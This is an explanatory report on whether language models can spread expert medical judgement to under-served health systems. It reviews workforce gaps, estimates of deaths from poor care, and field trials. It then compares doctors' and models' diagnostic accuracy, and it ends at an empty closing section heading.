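# Spreading Expert Medical Judgement Worldwide Through AI: Benefits, Evidence and Access

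## Why do so many people go without good medical care?

The quality of medical care varies widely between and within countries. A well-off patient in a large city can usually see a doctor who has years of specialist training and access to a laboratory, a pharmacy and an operating theatre. Most of the world's people cannot get such care. Companies, foundations and governments now propose to narrow this gap by using language models to provide some of an expert's judgement in places where no expert works. These models are AI systems trained on text, and they can answer questions and comment on notes in ordinary language.

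Some sick people never reach a clinic or hospital. Others do, but get the wrong diagnosis, the wrong drug or no follow-up. India made great progress on access to care but little on its quality. In about 2005, its government began paying women to give birth in health facilities under a scheme called Janani Suraksha Yojana. More than 50 million women did so, but deaths of mothers and newborns did not measurably fall. Kruk, Gage and colleagues (2018) point out in *Mortality due to low-quality health systems in the universal health coverage era* that many of these births took place in primary care centres whose staff lacked the skills to handle complications.

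### Too few staff

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors for every 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. Both figures come from *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a 2026 report by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues on a trial in Kenyan clinics. Specialists are even scarcer. *Medical specialists in LMICs*, a review of research on low- and middle-income countries, cites 1.4 surgeons per 100,000 people in Nigeria and 0.3 in Tanzania, against a benchmark of 20. In the poorer half of low- and middle-income countries, nine in ten people cannot get basic surgery.

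*Projected health workforce requirements and shortage for addressing the disease burden* (Asamani, Bediakon and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many health workers of all kinds, not only doctors, the 47 countries of the World Health Organization's African Region need. The study used each population's size, age and diseases to estimate the services it needs, then divided these by the work one trained person can do in a year. It found that the region needed 9.75 million staff in 2022 and had about 43% of them, a gap of about 5.6 million. It projects that the gap will reach 6.1 million by 2030, even though the workforce should grow by at least 40%, because the need will grow too. Such totals depend heavily on the method. Earlier estimates for the region range from 5.3 million to 9.2 million because they covered different occupations and used different thresholds.

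In *Expanding access to health care through AI*, the philanthropist Bill Gates writes that sub-Saharan Africa is short of nearly 6 million health care workers, and he doubts that any hiring drive could close the gap in the foreseeable future. Rwanda, for example, has one health care worker per 1,000 people, against a recommended four or so, and he writes that reaching that level would take 180 years at the present pace. Gates does not show how he calculated this, and the continent as a whole has moved much faster. Asamani and colleagues report that the African Region's staff in medicine, nursing, midwifery, dentistry and pharmacy rose from 11 to nearly 27 per 10,000 people between 2013 and 2022.

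Some trained health workers also have no job. In ten African countries that studied their health labour markets, 27% of graduates were unemployed. *Examining the supply and need of health workforce in Ethiopia* attributes this to tight public budgets, which left governments unable to hire the graduates of the medical and nursing schools they had expanded. Part of the shortage therefore comes from a lack of money, which will also limit any remedy that costs money.

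### Deaths after poor care, and deaths without care

*High-quality health systems in the Sustainable Development Goals era* (Kruk, Gage and colleagues, 2018) attributes 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries to poor care. The other 40% are deaths of people who did not use the health system. The 60% estimate is widely used and comes from the Lancet Global Health Commission, a panel of 30 academics, policymakers and health system experts.

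The calculation starts from case fatality, the share of people with an illness who die of it. Kruk and colleagues compared 137 low- and middle-income countries with 23 rich countries that have strong health systems, for 61 conditions, using data for 2016. They first removed the cases that public health measures could have prevented. For the cases that remained:

treatable deaths = (national case fatality − reference case fatality) × cases

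The researchers then used household surveys on who seeks care to divide these deaths between lack of care and poor care. Suppose 1,000 people fall ill and 100 die, but only 20 would have died in a good health system, so 80 of the deaths were treatable. If 400 of the 1,000 never sought care and 15% of them died, that is 60 deaths, of which 8 would have happened even with good care. Lack of care then accounts for 52 of the treatable deaths and poor care for the other 28. The 15% is the weak point because nobody records how often people die outside the health system. The researchers instead used a high case fatality rate from among countries in the same region.

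Treatable conditions killed 8.6 million people a year, 5.0 million of them after poor care and 3.6 million without care. Deaths after poor care made up 58% of these deaths, which the commission rounds to 60%. This share varies a good deal by region.

| Region | Deaths after poor care | Deaths without care |
|---|---|---|
| South Asia | 1.94 million | 1.07 million |
| East Asia | 0.66 million | 0.67 million |
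| Western sub-Saharan Africa | 0.35 million | 0.46 million |
| Eastern sub-Saharan Africa | 0.35 million | 0.37 million |
| Central sub-Saharan Africa | 0.14 million | 0.13 million |
| Southern sub-Saharan Africa | 0.09 million | 0.07 million |
| All 137 countries | 5.05 million | 3.60 million |

The four African rows add up to about 0.93 million deaths after poor care and 1.03 million without care, so slightly more people in sub-Saharan Africa still die because they don't reach care than because the care is poor. The 60% figure, which is heavily influenced by South Asia, fits poorer countries as a whole but not sub-Saharan Africa, where programmes such as the one in OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) plan to put AI tools into clinics.

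The split also differs by disease. Poor care accounts for 84% of the treatable deaths from heart disease and stroke but only 11% of those from cancer, because few cancer patients in these countries get any care.

These totals are uncertain. Some of the surveys on the use of care date from 2002–03, and where a country had no data, the researchers estimated values from its income, literacy and similar facts. The totals also depend on the comparison countries and the cases counted. When the researchers compared poorer countries with China, Cuba, Costa Rica and Chile instead of with rich ones, deaths after poor care fell to 3.2 million and deaths without care to 2.4 million. When they included cases that public health could have prevented, deaths after poor care rose to 7.6 million. (Gates cites 6 to 8 million deaths to which poor care contributes, and credits the World Health Organization.)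 Poor care was the larger cause in every variant, so that finding seems more reliable than the totals.

"Poor care" also covers more than bad judgement. Kruk and colleagues held the health system responsible for everything that happens after a patient first seeks help, including whether the patient comes back. They counted people with chronic conditions such as diabetes as users of care if they had visited a health facility even once in the past year. The 5 million deaths therefore include people whose diabetes nobody looked for and people who were diagnosed correctly but then lost touch with the clinic, so the figure is not an estimate of how many lives better diagnosis could save.

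Even so, wrong decisions are common. In the commission's review, Kruk and colleagues found that mothers and children receive less than half of the recommended clinical actions in a typical visit. Clinicians correctly manage fewer than half of suspected tuberculosis cases, and they often misdiagnose pneumonia, heart attacks and breathing failure in newborns. Many visits last five minutes.

### Who treats patients, and what good care contains

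In much of Africa and South Asia, patients see a health worker who doesn't have a medical degree. Kenya relies on clinical officers, who see patients on their own after a three-year diploma in clinical medicine. Agweyu and colleagues note that such practitioners often face complex decisions with no senior colleague to consult. Nurses do similar work in many countries. Community health workers, such as Ethiopia's health extension workers, have much shorter training, usually weeks or months, and cover a limited set of tasks such as recognising pneumonia in a child or handing out basic medicines.

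Many patients go to someone with no medical qualification. Researchers built a sample of practitioners by asking households in rural Bihar, in northern India, whom they had consulted, and 80% of the practitioners in it had no medical degree, even in traditional Indian medicine. The commission left such informal providers out of its review because there is so little data on them.

Expert judgement is one part of what a leading hospital offers. Kruk and colleagues describe high-quality care as a sequence: assessing the patient thoroughly, detecting other conditions, diagnosing accurately, treating promptly, referring the patient for hospital care or surgery where necessary, and following up to adjust treatment as the illness develops. Nearly every step draws on expertise, but somebody must also examine the patient, run the test, stock the drug and perform the operation. Advice cannot replace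 this work, whether it comes from a person or from software. Medicines and equipment do not guarantee good care either, as the commission found that counts of them are only weakly related to the quality of care patients receive.

### Knowing the treatment and giving it

A practitioner who treats a child wrongly may still know the right treatment. Researchers can check by testing the same person in two ways. In a written case, or vignette, an interviewer describes a patient from a script and the practitioner says what he or she would do. On another day, an actor comes to the practice unannounced and presents the same illness. Actors have an advantage over observers because people work differently when they know that someone is watching. The difference between the two results is called the know-do gap.

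Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues (2015), in *The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care for Childhood Diarrhea*, tested 340 practitioners in Bihar, which then had the highest infant mortality in India. The practitioners had agreed in advance to a visit from an actor but did not know when it would come. In one case, the actor played a father seeking help for his two-year-old son, who had diarrhoea but no signs of dehydration. The right treatment, which is cheap and widely available, is oral rehydration salts dissolved in water, with or without zinc, and no other drugs.

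In the interview, 3.5% of practitioners gave exactly that answer. Another 68.8% named the salts but added drugs the child did not need, while 20.9% prescribed antibiotics, steroids or other potentially harmful drugs and left out both the salts and the zinc. With the actor, no practitioner gave the correct treatment, and 71.9% prescribed something potentially harmful. The average consultation lasted 1.6 minutes. The practitioners' knowledge was poor, but their practice was much worse, even though most knew that the salts belonged in the treatment.

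The second case was a child with severe pneumonia. Only 8.8% of practitioners prescribed the correct drugs in the interview and 13.0% did so for the actor, so few knew the answer and, unlike in the first case, they did no worse with the actor than in the interview. Neither figure reflects whether they sent the child to hospital, which the case also required. Practitioners with more knowledge treated diarrhoea better, but the researchers found no such link for pneumonia.

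Similar gaps appear among other providers and for other diseases, which suggests that the result isn't only due to the actor playing the father coming without a child, or to most of the sample having no medical training. Das, Kwan and colleagues (2015), in *Use of standardised patients to assess quality of tuberculosis care*, sent actors with symptoms of tuberculosis to practitioners in Delhi. Those with a medical degree managed the case better than the rest, but across the sample practice fell well short of knowledge. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* reports that the Delhi providers chose a chest X-ray or sputum test 62 percentage points more often in the written case than with the actor, and that the difference in a Chinese study was 47 points. In Ethiopia, *Know-do gap for sick child care and drivers of knowledge and practice* found that 76%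 of health extension workers could name cough or fast breathing as a sign of pneumonia, but 47% asked about cough or difficult breathing when seeing a sick child.

Why practitioners do less than they know is harder to establish. Haste is an obvious possible reason when a consultation lasts 96 seconds. Money is another, since more than half of the unqualified practitioners in Bihar sold drugs themselves, which may give them a reason to prescribe. Mohanan and colleagues recommend monitoring and incentives in addition to training. A tool that gives advice can make up for missing knowledge, but it is much less clear that it can overcome haste or a financial interest. Kruk and colleagues found that programmes to change how individual clinicians behave dominate efforts to improve care, although many have only a modest effect and are hard to expand or sustain.

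### How researchers judge a tool that gives advice

Decision support is software that advises a health worker, who still makes the decision. In the Kenyan trial, a language model analysed a clinical officer's notes as the officer typed them into a patient's electronic record. It then made suggestions about diagnosis and treatment, which the officer could accept, change or ignore.

Researchers can assess such a tool by what clinicians do (a process measure) or by what happens to patients (a patient outcome). In Kenya, experts assessed process by reviewing the records of 2,000 visits and rating whether the diagnosis and treatment plan were appropriate. Patient outcomes include recovery, a return with the same illness, admission to hospital and death. Agweyu and colleagues chose "treatment failure", a composite of bad events within 14 days of the visit, as their main outcome.

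Process measures are easier to work with than deaths and admissions, which are so rare in primary care that a study needs a great many patients to detect a change in them. But a process measure can improve without any improvement in health. Kruk and colleagues give the example of the share of births with a skilled attendant, a common indicator of progress in maternal health. It does not reflect the quality of care at the birth, and they warn that it can lead to false complacency.

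## Why might AI spread expert judgement, and what does the argument assume?

A doctor can examine one patient at a time, and a country that wants another doctor has to wait years for one. A language model can answer thousands of health workers at once, and a new copy needs no training. The case for spreading expert judgement through AI builds on this difference. It has six premises:

1. Expert judgement is scarce in the places where most sick people live.
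2. Language models have this judgement, or nearly have it.
3. Another copy costs almost nothing.
4. The advice will reach the person who decides on the treatment.
5. That person will act on it.
6. The action will improve the patient's health.

There is good evidence that experts are scarce. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that an AI system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. Copying software is cheap, although computers, connections and staff time are not. Further progress in AI will strengthen this part of the argument, but it will do much less to get the advice to the prescriber, persuade them, or make the treatment work.

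### What the advocates propose

Gates argues from fairness that people in poorer countries shouldn't have to wait decades for new technology. He writes that health workers there see too many patients with too little up-to-date guidance or administrative help, and he expects AI to save lives by bringing better care to many more people. He says the tools will support health workers rather than replace them. But he wants the tools used in homes as well as clinics, and he doesn't say whether a health worker would be present in the home.

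OpenAI, the Gates Foundation's partner in the Horizon 1000 programme, argues that AI's abilities have advanced much faster than its use. In health care, it sees the challenge as turning powerful models into tools that work in everyday practice. On this view, the models are already good enough. OpenAI wants to help health workers navigate complex guidelines and to reduce their paperwork, which are more modest uses than providing a specialist's opinion on every patient.

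Microsoft's reasons have more to do with cost. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, point to growing demand for health care and unsustainably rising costs. The company is now building a medical model with the Mayo Clinic, one of the best-known American hospitals. Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* presents this as a way to make expert medical intelligence available to millions more people, and in the Mayo Clinic's announcement, its chief executive, Gianrico Farrugia, speaks of "bringing more of Mayo Clinic to more patients". Both are making the copying argument. Microsoft plans to offer the model to organisations worldwide, but the Mayo Clinic's own clinicians, who need it least, will use it first. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also notes that the simulation used to test Microsoft's earlier diagnostic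 system did not establish patient outcomes, and that a hospital study is still to come.

Brey, Gitau and colleagues (2026), two of whom work for the Gates Foundation, make a more detailed proposal in *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care*. They imagine AI as an "expert in the pocket" at every level of a health system, from patients looking after themselves to community health workers, general doctors and specialists. If each level can handle harder problems, more patients can get help at a lower, cheaper level. Because a rural nurse may treat more than 70 patients a day, they want a tool to help at the hardest moments without adding work. They also want evidence from clinics under routine conditions, and would slow the spread of any tool that lacked it.

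Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that he is less confident that AI can address inequality and economic growth than that it can invent new technologies. He argues that intelligence directly helps research, whereas an economy is full of human constraints, such as corruption, weak institutions and people's distrust of treatments that work. Even so, among the problems of poor countries, he is perhaps most optimistic about distributing health interventions. He guesses that about half of the health benefits of AI could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of the arrival of "powerful AI", by which he means systems that surpass leading human experts in most fields.

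Amodei's examples explain his optimism, but they have little to do with consultations. He cites the campaign that eradicated smallpox, a malaria vaccine that people would need only once, and the release of mosquitoes that can't carry disease. These measures need good central planning and at most one contact with each person, whereas medical advice requires whoever is on duty to make a good decision at every visit. It therefore faces the human constraints that worry him elsewhere.

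### Checking, advising and acting alone

How much the argument must assume depends on who receives the advice. OpenAI and Gates mainly describe a model that guides or checks a health worker. That worker has examined the patient, can get the advice while deciding what to do, and can reject a bad suggestion. But such a tool helps only people who reach a clinic, and does nothing for most of those who die without care.

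A model that advises patients could reach some of them. The patient would have to notice and describe the symptoms that matter, without a physical examination, and would usually still need to go to a clinic or a drug shop for treatment. Brey and colleagues still see a benefit, because families often spend time and money on a visit only to learn that home care would have been enough. Good advice could spare them the journey, or send them sooner if there are danger signs. Products of this kind may suit other people better. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Pushes Toward 'Medical Superintelligence' in Healthcare* describes Copilot Health, a Microsoft service that combines data from wearable devices with a person's records and laboratory results from American hospitals. People who have never had a laboratory test would get little from it, and Microsoft does not intend it to give clinical diagnoses.

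A model could also order tests or prescribe drugs without human approval. Nobody would have to persuade a health worker to follow its advice, and the number of patients treated would no longer depend on the number of staff. But no clinician would be there to catch an error. Brey and colleagues reject this approach for primary care and want health workers to be able to override any advice.

The proposed remedy only partly fits the problem. A shortage of health workers is an argument for something that can do their work. A tool that checks existing staff may make each of them better, but it eases the shortage only to the extent that it saves them time. The case for such a tool rests mainly on the poor quality of care that patients now receive.

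### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 patients visit a clinic where a model checks every care plan, meaning the diagnosis, tests, prescriptions and advice that a health worker records for a patient. The numbers here are invented. The health workers write a wrong plan for 100 of the patients. The model flags 60 of these errors, and the health workers accept 30 of the corrections. The pharmacy has the right drug for 21 of those 30 patients. Most of the 21 would have recovered anyway, and a few are too ill for the drug to help, so the correction changes the outcome for 2.

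As a formula:

patients helped = 1,000 × 10% × 60% × 50% × 70% × 9.5% ≈ 2

The shares are multiplied together, so doubling any one of them doubles the result, but some can grow more than others. The table changes one share at a time, holding the others constant.

| Link in the chain | Share in the example | Patients helped if the share rises by 10 points | Patients helped if the share reaches 100% |
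|---|---|---|---|
| The model notices the error | 60% | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| The health worker accepts the correction | 50% | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| The drug is available | 70% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| The new treatment changes the outcome | 9.5% | 4.1 | 21 |

A model that detected every error would help 3.3 patients instead of 2. If health workers accepted every correction, the gain would be slightly larger. Even with perfect detection, full acceptance and a pharmacy that never ran out of stock, the clinic would help only 9 or 10 patients, because most wrong plans in this example do not change what happens to the patient.

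The share of corrections that change the outcome therefore matters most. No clinic could raise it to 100%, but it depends a good deal on which errors the model catches. A missed pneumonia can kill a baby, while a needless antibiotic for a cold rarely changes the outcome. A tool that caught fewer errors, but more of the dangerous ones, could save more lives. The choice of clinic also matters, because the same tool helps 4 patients where health workers get 200 plans wrong instead of 100.

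Helping two patients in 1,000 may still be worth the money. At five cents a check, the clinic would pay $50 to help two people, before the cost of computers, training and drugs. Low cost is the advocates' best answer to the objection that so many patients are lost between the steps. But a benefit this small would be very hard to detect. If 5% of patients had a bad outcome without the tool and 4.8% had one with it, a trial would need about 180,000 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of finding the difference, and even more if it assigned whole clinics to each arm.

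The calculation also leaves out the 900 patients whose plans were already right. Suppose the model incorrectly flags 5% of those plans as wrong, and health workers follow its advice half the time. Then 22 or 23 patients get a worse plan, about as many as the 21 who received a better treatment. The tool's overall benefit then depends on how well health workers can tell good advice from bad, and on how serious the errors it corrects are compared with those it causes.

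Some evidence suggests that health workers find it difficult to tell good AI advice from bad. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, studied two clinics in Nigeria where a model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Health workers followed about a third of them. They were only slightly more likely than chance to choose the recommendations that brought their plan closer to that of a doctor who had examined the same patient. If staff accept advice almost at random, those who accept more of it will follow more bad advice as well as more good advice.

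### Can better judgement save lives in a poorly equipped clinic?

The last premise, that the action will improve health, predates AI, and researchers have tested it by sending doctors to places with almost none. Okeke (2023), in *When a Doctor Falls from the Sky*, worked with the Nigerian government to place doctors at random in public health centres, apparently for the first time anywhere. Okeke's 2021 working paper describes 180 centres in five states, each serving about 7,000 people with around five staff, almost none of them doctors. Sixty centres were to get a newly trained doctor for a year, another sixty got an additional mid-level worker trained like the existing staff, and the rest got nobody. No centre received additional drugs or equipment. Comparing the doctors with the mid-level workers separates the effect of skill from the effect of having an extra worker.

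The study followed 9,126 children born in these communities. Where the programme assigned a doctor, deaths in the first week of life fell by 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points, or about a fifth. An additional mid-level worker made no measurable difference. The fall was mostly among children born several months after the doctor arrived, whose mothers had more chance to see the doctor. McManus, Richardson and colleagues (2023) reran the analysis on the original data in *A Replication of "When a Doctor Falls from the Sky"*, tried other statistical methods and got much the same estimates.

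The doctors were more skilled than the mid-level workers. Okeke found that a doctor at the 20th percentile scored roughly the same on tests of clinical knowledge as a mid-level worker at the 80th. When observers sat in on consultations, doctors were more likely to examine the patient, follow guidelines and reach a diagnosis. One doctor wrote of correcting many wrong diagnoses because staff had treated every child with a fever for malaria, including children with tonsillitis or pneumonia. Another report describes a woman bleeding after childbirth because tissue was left in her womb, whom staff had told to use pads. An AI model might have suggested the right diagnoses, but somebody would still have had to look into the child's throat and remove the tissue.

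The effect is surprisingly large for the number of women the doctors saw. According to women's health cards, the share who saw a doctor in pregnancy or at the birth rose by about 22 percentage points. If the whole fall in deaths came from those women's babies, the babies' risk must have dropped by two to four percentage points, which is hard to believe when the average risk was only about 3.6%. The doctors probably saw many of the most dangerous cases, and they also seem to have improved their colleagues' work. Heads of the health centres were more likely to credit doctors than mid-level workers with teaching other staff and introducing new ways to manage patients. Chance may also have made the estimate too large.

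The experiment is good evidence that more skill can save lives even when the drugs and the building stay the same. It is weaker evidence that advice alone would do so, because the skill came from a person who could examine, treat, refer and teach.

Sending doctors is also slow and expensive, and large programmes can go wrong. Brazil's More Doctors programme placed 17,000 doctors, most of them Cuban, in primary care. Hone, Powell-Jackson and colleagues found in *Impact of the Programa Mais médicos (more doctors Programme)* that the gains were undermined by poor targeting and by towns replacing existing doctors with the new ones. A government with access to cheap AI advice could make the same mistake by employing fewer clinicians.

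### Moving the expertise without the expert

Project ECHO, a programme at the University of New Mexico, comes closer to what AI advocates have in mind, because the specialists stayed where they were. They used video calls to coach primary care clinicians in treating hepatitis C, a virus that damages the liver. *Hepatitis C elimination*, a review of the disease's diagnosis and treatment, explains that specialists had handled this work because the drugs of the time took 24 to 48 weeks or more, often caused side effects and frequently failed.

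Mitruka, Thornton and colleagues (2014), in *Expanding Primary Care Capacity to Treat Hepatitis C Virus Infection*, estimated that of about 3 million Americans with the virus, 38% were in care for it, 11% had been treated and 6% were cured. Treatment cured more than half of the patients who got it, but fewer than a third of those in care ever did. Coaching more clinicians to give the treatment was meant to narrow that gap.

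In *Outcomes of Treatment for Hepatitis C Virus Infection by Primary Care Providers* (2011), Arora, Thornton and colleagues followed 407 patients who had never been treated for hepatitis C. Some went to the university's specialist clinic, and the others saw coached clinicians at 21 sites in rural areas and prisons. Treatment cleared the virus in 57.5% of the university clinic's patients and 58.2% of the others.

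This is a good patient outcome, but the study has limits. It was not randomised, so the two groups may have differed from the start. It also had so few patients that the true cure rates could differ by up to about ten percentage points in either direction. The study is good evidence that coached clinicians can do about as well as specialists, but it had no group of rural clinicians who treated the disease without coaching, so we can't tell how much of the result was due to the coaching.

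Later drugs made much of the specialists' skill unnecessary. Patients now take one pill a day for 8 to 12 weeks, with few side effects, and at least 95% are cured. *Hepatitis C elimination* cites the ASCEND study, in which nurse practitioners and primary care doctors new to the disease had three hours of training. Nurse practitioners cured 89.3% of their patients, primary care doctors 86.9% and specialists 83.8%. A simpler treatment can thus spread good care more effectively than advice on a difficult one. Still, fewer than half of the patients were getting the new drugs between 2014 and 2016, according to *Association of the Extension for Community Healthcare Outcomes Project*, a study of the programme's effect on their use. It lists the price of the drugs, distance and the lack of specialists among the main barriers in rural areas.

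### When better practice did not save lives

The BetterBirth trial in Uttar Pradesh, India, is the main warning against judging a programme by what clinicians do. Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues (2017), in *Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India*, paired 120 government health facilities and randomly chose one in each pair for coaching. Nurse coaches helped birth attendants use a World Health Organization checklist of 28 practices that prevent deaths in childbirth. They visited each facility about 42 times in eight months, at first twice a week. The programme provided paper copies of the checklist but no other supplies, no money and no clinical training.

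Birth attendants' practice improved a great deal. Observers in 15 of the pairs checked whether attendants carried out 18 of the practices. After two months of coaching, attendants carried out 73% of them, compared with 42% in the other facilities. Four months after the coaching ended, the figures were 62% and 44%.

Health did not improve in the trial, which covered 157,145 mothers and their newborns. In the coached facilities, 15.1% of these pairs had a bad outcome within a week (a stillbirth, the death of the mother or baby, or a severe complication for the mother), compared with 15.3% in the other facilities. The margin of error runs from a 17% reduction in risk to an 18% increase, so the 15% reduction the researchers had hoped for is still possible. But the best estimate is close to no effect, and they found no difference in deaths alone either.

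Semrau and colleagues reject the idea that the practices are useless, since separate evidence supports each of them. Some of their other findings suggest why the coaching did not reduce deaths. Coached attendants measured blood pressure more often, but they did not give more magnesium sulfate, which prevents fits in women whose blood pressure is dangerously high. Adherence to hand hygiene reached only 35%. Staff may also have lacked the skill to deal with complications, and the supplies or the hospitals that took difficult cases may have been poor. The researchers mostly did not measure these things, so their explanations remain plausible guesses.

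Two later analyses of the trial do not settle the question. *Does adherence to evidence-based practices during childbirth prevent perinatal mortality?* covers 3,274 observed births. Each additional practice was associated with 18% lower odds of stillbirth or death within a week of birth. This association may exist partly because staff who are trying to revive a newborn have no time for routine steps.

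In *Unpacking the null*, Delaney, Miller and colleagues (2019) examined 30 characteristics of the facilities and their patients, including staffing, training and supplies. Only three predicted deaths around birth: how many women in the district could read, where the facility was, and how many newborns had died there before. They also estimated that, in the smallest third of facilities, 17 babies per 1,000 died with coaching and 38 without. This estimate covers only the months of intensive coaching and leaves out cases that staff sent elsewhere. The benefit would be enormous, but the researchers looked for it after they knew that the trial had failed, and such searches often find chance differences. The result is a good reason to run another trial in small facilities, but not to assume that coaching works there.

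### Earlier software that gave advice

Decision support is older than language models. In rule-based systems, programmers write the rules in advance, for instance to warn a doctor who is about to prescribe two drugs that interact badly. Brey and colleagues describe the average gains from such systems as modest and say the software often got in the way of clinicians' work. They cite *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020), a review of controlled trials in which the systems increased the share of patients who received the recommended care by an average of 5.8 percentage points. In the 30 trials that reported clinical results, such as whether patients reached their target blood pressure, the median gain was 0.3 percentage points.

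A language model may do better than older rule-based systems because it can read ordinary notes and comment on problems that nobody wrote a rule for. That would help catch errors and perhaps persuade staff who have learned to ignore clumsy alerts. It would not help turn better care into better health, the step where the older systems lost most of their effect. Brey and colleagues propose combining a language model with fixed logic from clinical guidelines, so that the tool is easy to use but people can still check what it recommends.

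### What the successful programmes had in common

All these programmes set out to spread sound medicine, so the quality of the advice doesn't explain why some worked better than others. In Nigeria, the person with the better judgement treated the patient directly, so no one had to pass the advice on. In New Mexico, the specialists and clinicians worked on a single disease. Their patients already had a diagnosis and access to the drugs, and their recovery depended largely on completing the treatment. The BetterBirth coaches had to improve many small actions at once, in facilities where the staff may not have been able to rescue a mother or baby when something went wrong.

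This comparison covers few programmes and very different diseases, so it can only suggest where AI might help. A model that checks care plans resembles the BetterBirth coaching in that it gives a clinic only advice. Rethink Priorities' *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development* recommends that funders pay for local infrastructure and staff as well as AI tools, and BetterBirth is a good reason to do so. The model also resembles Project ECHO, because its advice concerns the particular patient and treatment. It therefore seems most likely to save lives where a health worker is about to make a dangerous mistake and the right treatment is available, as when a child with pneumonia is about to be sent home with malaria pills even though the clinic has antibiotics.

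## How closely do language models match doctors on written and simulated cases?

Language models can spread expert medical judgement only if they have it. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from tests that compare doctors' and models' answers to the same cases. Models now outperform doctors in most of these comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. The significance of these results depends on how much of a doctor's work the test includes and which doctors took part.

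### How the tests work

The simplest test is a full written case. The doctor or model receives the patient's history, physical examination findings and laboratory results all at once, then names the disease or says what to do next. Medical AI has usually worked this way, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

In a simulated consultation, an actor plays the patient from a script, and the doctor or model must ask questions to learn the facts. A stepwise case opens with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or model must ask for everything else, including blood test and scan results, and so won't find out about a tumour without ordering the scan that shows it.

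When a case has a known diagnosis, graders can check answers against it. Some tests count only the first choice, while others give credit if the right disease appears in a list of three or ten, which can change scores considerably. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, tabulates the main comparisons of doctors and models. In one of them, Tu and colleagues (2025) tested AMIE, Google's language model for medical conversations, in simulated consultations covering 159 scenarios. AMIE put the right disease first in 78% of them and among its top three in 90%, compared with 66% and 76% for primary care doctors.

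A treatment plan rarely has one right answer, so studies either have experts rate the plan or score it against a rubric, a list written by doctors of what a good answer should contain. HealthBench Professional (Hicks and colleagues, 2026) applies rubrics to the kind of question that clinicians ask a chatbot, which is closer to daily use than a puzzle with one solution. It has 525 tasks, each with its own rubric, and 190 doctors from 26 specialties contributed to it. A score measures how well a model's answers meet those doctors' criteria, not the share of patients the model would diagnose correctly. The tasks may also differ from what clinicians usually ask, because the researchers kept only about one in 29 of the conversations they considered.

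### Doctors with a model to help them

In a 2024 trial, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors six written cases based on real patients and randomly chose which doctors could use GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models. Doctors without it scored 74% for their diagnostic reasoning, and doctors with it scored 76%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so a doctor who copied its answers would have done far better than the average doctor who used it as an adviser. The scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the trial still matters as evidence on how AI assistance affects doctors' performance.

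*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists two other trials that measured the same three things. The last column below shows how far doctors' scores moved towards the model's when they had its help.

| Trial | Doctors | Doctors with the model | Model alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (2024), diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| McDuff and colleagues (2025), right disease in a list of ten | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |
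| Goh and colleagues (2025), decisions about care | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |

Assistance can therefore help doctors, and in the third trial it brought them almost level with the model. But doctors with a model didn't beat the model alone in any of the three trials. If doctors could reliably accept its good suggestions and reject its bad ones, the pair should have done better than either alone. It is unclear why the share varies so much, since the trials differed in task, model and doctors. One possible reason is that a doctor who has settled on one disease has to give it up to follow the model, whereas a doctor listing ten can include both ideas.

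Training might help doctors use the advice better. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, describes a trial in Lahore, Pakistan, in which Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers. The doctors then worked through six written cases. Those who saw only accurate AI suggestions averaged 84.9%, while those whose suggestions included three with deliberate errors averaged 73.3%. In one of the three, a woman's drooping eyelids and blood antibodies pointed to myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease that makes muscles tire quickly. The AI suggested ALS, which is fatal, and cited muscle test results that the doctors had never received. Since everyone took the course, the trial can't show how much it helped, but bad advice still misled some doctors who had taken it.

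For a tool that advises health workers, the relevant score is that of doctors who used the model. The model's score on its own may greatly overstate the benefit, but it matters more for proposals to let the model advise patients directly or act alone.

### Real emergency patients

Brodeur and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, ran six experiments with more than 100 doctors and OpenAI's o1, an early "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. On written cases, o1 scored 97% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for doctors. For decisions about care, it scored 89%, compared with 34% for doctors. GPT-4 had scored 43.7% for such decisions in the 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues. A score of 97% leaves little room for improvement, so we can no longer learn much from written cases like these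 about whether newer models are better.

One experiment used 76 real patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model and doctors gave second opinions based on the information available at triage, when staff decide how urgently a patient needs care and where. The model named the exact diagnosis or something very close to it in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% for doctors. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes one patient whose records led the model to suggest, correctly, that lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body, had inflamed the heart.

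This is better evidence than a teaching case because the records came from patients the hospital was treating. The lead is much smaller, though, at nine patients out of 76, so chance may account for part of it. The model also worked from text alone, without X-rays or other images, and nobody tested whether reading its opinion would have changed the emergency doctors' minds.

### Microsoft's simulated panel of doctors

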